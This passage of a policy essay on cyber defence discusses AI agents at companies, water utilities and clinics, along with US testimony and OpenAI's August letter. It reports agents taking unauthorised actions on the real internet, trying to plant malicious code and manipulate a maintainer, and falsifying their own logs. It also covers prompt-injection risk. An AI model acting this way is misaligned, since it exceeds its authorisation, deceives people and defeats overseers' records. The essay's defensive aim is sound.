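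One answer Johnson gives to Burlison's question is that the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent to access a computer without authorisation, and in many of the recent attacks no human had asked the agents to break in. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a witness who favoured existing law, replied that people still "designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives" and supervised the runs. The law can require them to take reasonable care and hold them responsible if they don't. According to White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, Chilson thinks the Federal Trade Commission could already investigate AI developers' security, and could set a clear duty to reduce grave risks if current law proved too weak.

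Burlison's worry about delay is a good argument against detailed technical rules, especially a licensing scheme based on a definition of AGI, which would be premature while experts can't agree on one. It is a weaker argument against requiring laboratories to report serious incidents or admit outside testers, because those requirements would still be useful even if the models changed completely while Congress was debating.

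### Operators of critical infrastructure

The main concern for a water company or power grid operator is a capable attacker, whether people direct the attack or AI agents carry it out alone. Few infrastructure operators hold model weights that could be stolen, but data centres that train frontier models do.

The basics are harder here because operators often can't patch. A controller that runs a pump may be twenty years old, its maker may no longer issue fixes, and installing one could mean shutting off the water. Operators can instead use a compensating control, which protects a flawed machine without repairing it. For example, a utility can put its pump controllers behind a one-way link, which physically carries data in only one direction. Pressure readings still reach the office, but no command can travel back, so even a highly skilled intruder who steals the office manager's password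 can't reach the pumps through the link.

The one-way link is unusually good protection against future AI because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. An attacker could still trick an engineer into carrying an infected memory stick to the controller, so the utility has to secure that route too. The link also prevents engineers from adjusting the pumps from home at night. In December 2025, CISA and agencies in several allied countries advised operators to make sure that people can override any AI they connect to industrial equipment, and that the AI fails safely.

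Paying for all this is difficult. After attacks on water systems, Representative Josh Gottheimer and co-sponsors from both parties proposed a $100 million pilot programme, run by CISA, that would give infrastructure operators free access to frontier models (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). If the whole amount were divided among the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, each would get about $2,000, and nothing would be left for power companies or hospitals. A pilot doesn't have to reach everyone, but even the utilities it reaches will benefit little from a model if they have nobody to fix the flaws it finds.

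Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky take better account of this in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026). They want stronger defences at large utilities, hands-on help for small ones, and federal support for both. Sending an engineer to ten small utilities to separate their pumps from their office networks would probably prevent more harm than buying ten new subscriptions to an AI model.

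Operators also depend on one another. *Online Scams Crypto Fraud and Digital Extortion* (Stifel, 2026) describes an Institute for Security and Technology project that works with hospital communities on the resilience of their water utilities. A hospital with excellent backups still can't run dialysis without water. It could find out this year how many hours its tanks would last, which would also be useful to know if a pipe burst. Replacing working machinery with "AGI-proof" equipment would be premature, because nobody knows how to test for that.

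### Large companies and their own agents

A large company has to defend itself against both capable attackers and the AI agents it has installed. In *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), security executives acknowledged that incidents at AI laboratories may not apply broadly to businesses that don't test such models. But they warned companies not to assume that an AI provider's built-in safeguards will meet their needs.

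A test by Britain's AI Security Institute supports them. Researchers ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and there was also an attempt to manipulate a maintainer into giving approval. Bhushan (2026) points out in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that none of this required escaping the sandbox. The agents could do more than the testers intended. Companies can narrow that gap with controls they mostly know already.

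Each agent should have its own identity. If a purchasing agent logs in as Maria from accounts and approves a strange payment, the payment will be recorded as hers, and closing the account will lock her out too. If the agent has its own account, the security team can see what it did and cut it off without disturbing anyone. If its digital key also expires every hour, a thief who copies the key has only an hour to use it, unless the agent's account lets the thief request another. *CISOs can seize moments of opportunity among the AI chaos* (Davison, 2026) reports Gartner's prediction that by 2028 a quarter of breaches will come through AI agents because of poorly managed machine identities and access rules. The forecast comes from a company that sells advice to CISOs, but stolen access tokens have already caused serious breaches.

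Permissions then limit what the identity can do. The purchasing agent might be allowed to read invoices and prepare payments, but not to change a supplier's bank details. The NCSC warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, because a language model doesn't reliably separate instructions from the material it is working on. A company should therefore assume that somebody will eventually hijack the agent, and give it only the access whose misuse the company could survive.

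Segmentation applies the same idea to the network. The company can run its agents in a compartment that connects only to the invoice system and a short list of outside addresses. The agents then can't reach the payroll database, even if they have obtained the password.

Patching has to get faster too. In May, written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) called for a response in close to real time. A company can let browsers and laptops update automatically and accept that an update will occasionally break something. For payroll servers, it can test a fix on a copy overnight, install it on 5% of the servers in the morning, and update the rest if nothing fails. A faulty update would then stop only that 5%.

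Investigators need logs to work out why an agent did something. The logs should record who started the task, which version of the model ran, what the agent read, which tools it used and with whose credentials, and when. Without the text the agent read, investigators can't tell whether it followed an instruction hidden in an invoice or made a mistake. The company should collect these records from the systems the agent uses and store them where the agent can't change them, because OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records in July. Full logs contain confidential data, so the company has to protect them too.

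All of these limits make agents less useful. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) reports that CISOs are trying to restrain over-privileged agents while keeping the benefits. If the purchasing agent handles 400 invoices a day and a person takes two minutes to check each one, checking them all would take more than 13 hours, leaving little reason to have the agent. If only 20 invoices exceed $5,000, checking just those would take 40 minutes. But a hijacked agent could keep each payment at $4,900, so the company also needs a limit on the daily total.

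An exercise is a good way to find that kind of gap. It might begin with a supplier calling to ask why it has received the same $4,900 payment forty times. The team then has to identify the agent, cancel its key, check whether it passed the key to another agent, reconstruct what happened from the logs, and pay the other suppliers by hand for two days. Somebody should time each step. If it takes three hours to find out who owns the agent, the company needs a list of its agents more than a new security product.

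Companies are also tempted to give defensive agents broad powers so that they can respond quickly. According to White, Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks told the December hearing that security teams face too much fast-moving data for people to handle alone, and should use AI to detect and contain attacks autonomously. His employer sells such tools, though he is probably right about the volume of data. But an agent that can disconnect any computer is itself over-privileged. A hospital group might let an agent isolate a receptionist's laptop without approval, but require a person to approve disconnecting the pharmacy.

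Every measure described so far helps against present threats. The prospect of AGI mainly justifies stricter versions of these measures, such as shorter-lived keys and logs designed to survive deliberate tampering by a skilled agent. Only the case for a separate AGI programme with its own staff depends on the AGI forecast.

### What the August letter and the December testimony ask for

OpenAI's open letter of 27 August 2026, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, had about 150 signatories by early September, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. Its warning about the coming months is too general for a CISO to do much with.

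The signatories' specific requests are more useful. They want every organisation to fix its highest-risk weaknesses, check that the fixes worked, and restrict access. Where patching would interrupt an essential service, they recommend compensating controls. They suggest using cheaper AI models for broad checks and frontier models only for the hardest problems, which is sensible on a limited budget. They want security companies to test continuously against frontier AI and give infrastructure operators practical help. They ask governments to fund essential services that lack staff or money. They ask AI companies to provide model access, funding and training, and to make each agent's actions traceable to whoever is accountable for the agent.

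But the letter doesn't specify amounts or deadlines, so nobody can tell whether a signatory has done its share. "Significant funding" from an AI company could mean $1 million or $1 billion. The signatories also want organisations to treat the work as urgently as an incident that outranks everything except critical business operations, which a team can do for a fortnight but hardly for a year.

The published list of signatories to OpenAI's letter includes many technology, security and finance companies. Hugging Face, the victim of July's attack, and SentinelOne, which employs one of the best-known sceptics about AI takeover, both signed. The list includes no hospital, water utility or local government, though the letter repeatedly refers to them and they would have the least money to carry out its advice.

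In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* went further and proposed legal duties. Governments would require AI developers, services that host models, organisations that deploy them and users to secure the systems they each control. This would regulate OpenAI but also spread responsibility widely. A clinic that uses an AI scheduling tool would presumably have duties too, but far less ability to carry them out.

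Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology made narrower requests in testimony on 2 December. He spoke of a coming storm, but the institute says he based his case on three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage. He wanted the government to implement the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022. Once implemented, it would require operators to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. According to White, Leiserson told the hearing that without these reports, the government sees incidents through a "soda straw".

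IT-ISAC, the technology industry's information-sharing group, wants CISA to narrow what operators must report, because too many minor reports would distract CISA's analysts. That is a serious worry for an agency that has lost a third of its staff. But it is mostly an argument about where to set the threshold, and a narrow rule could still cover an AI agent that shuts down a water plant. Such reports would help defend against present attackers and would also show whether agents were causing more harm each year, which no one arguing about AGI knows now.

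### Small organisations

The objection to nearly all this advice is that small organisations can't do even the basics. A clinic whose two-person IT team also repairs the printers won't install fixes within hours, review an agent's logs or hold an exercise every quarter. Telling its staff to worry about AGI would be premature, and might do harm if they spent an afternoon on it instead of testing the backups.

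For a small organization such as a clinic, the relevant concern is attackers with better tools. A clinic has no AI model weights to steal, and it can largely avoid trouble from its own AI agents by not giving them administrator access. Its list of precautions can be short: multi-factor login, automatic updates, a backup that an intruder can't reach, and a contact to call if its systems stop working. A company that manages many clients' computers can do much of this for a monthly fee, but a break-in there could expose all of its clients at once.

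The rest of the burden has to move to somebody else, most obviously suppliers. Stifel calls software that is secure by design one of the most effective ways to improve cybersecurity. At a House hearing in June, Jack Cable likewise argued that companies and governments should prevent flaws before software goes into use rather than rely on fixing them later, according to NewKerala (2026). This is more efficient because one supplier can remove a flaw once, while ten thousand clinics would each have to install the patch.

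Suppliers have had little reason to make their software secure. Customers rarely see the difference between secure and insecure software before they buy, and they pay for most of the damage from a break-in. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to change this by making manufacturers responsible for the security of connected products and for issuing updates. Its main requirements are due to apply from December 2027. Suppliers will pass on some of the cost, so a clinic that can't afford to hire security experts will pay more for its software but should need less expertise.

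New rules also don't help a hospital with a scanner it bought in 2015 and can't replace until 2030. Until such equipment is replaced, small organisations need people and money. Leiserson told the December hearing that the government "needs to stand in" for organisations without the resources to respond, and his institute has a project on what it calls "cyber-poor" operators of services that keep people alive. A grant that takes a year to approve would arrive long after an attack. The May testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security called for flexible grants, because states may have to deal with a new flaw themselves before the software's maker has a patch ready.
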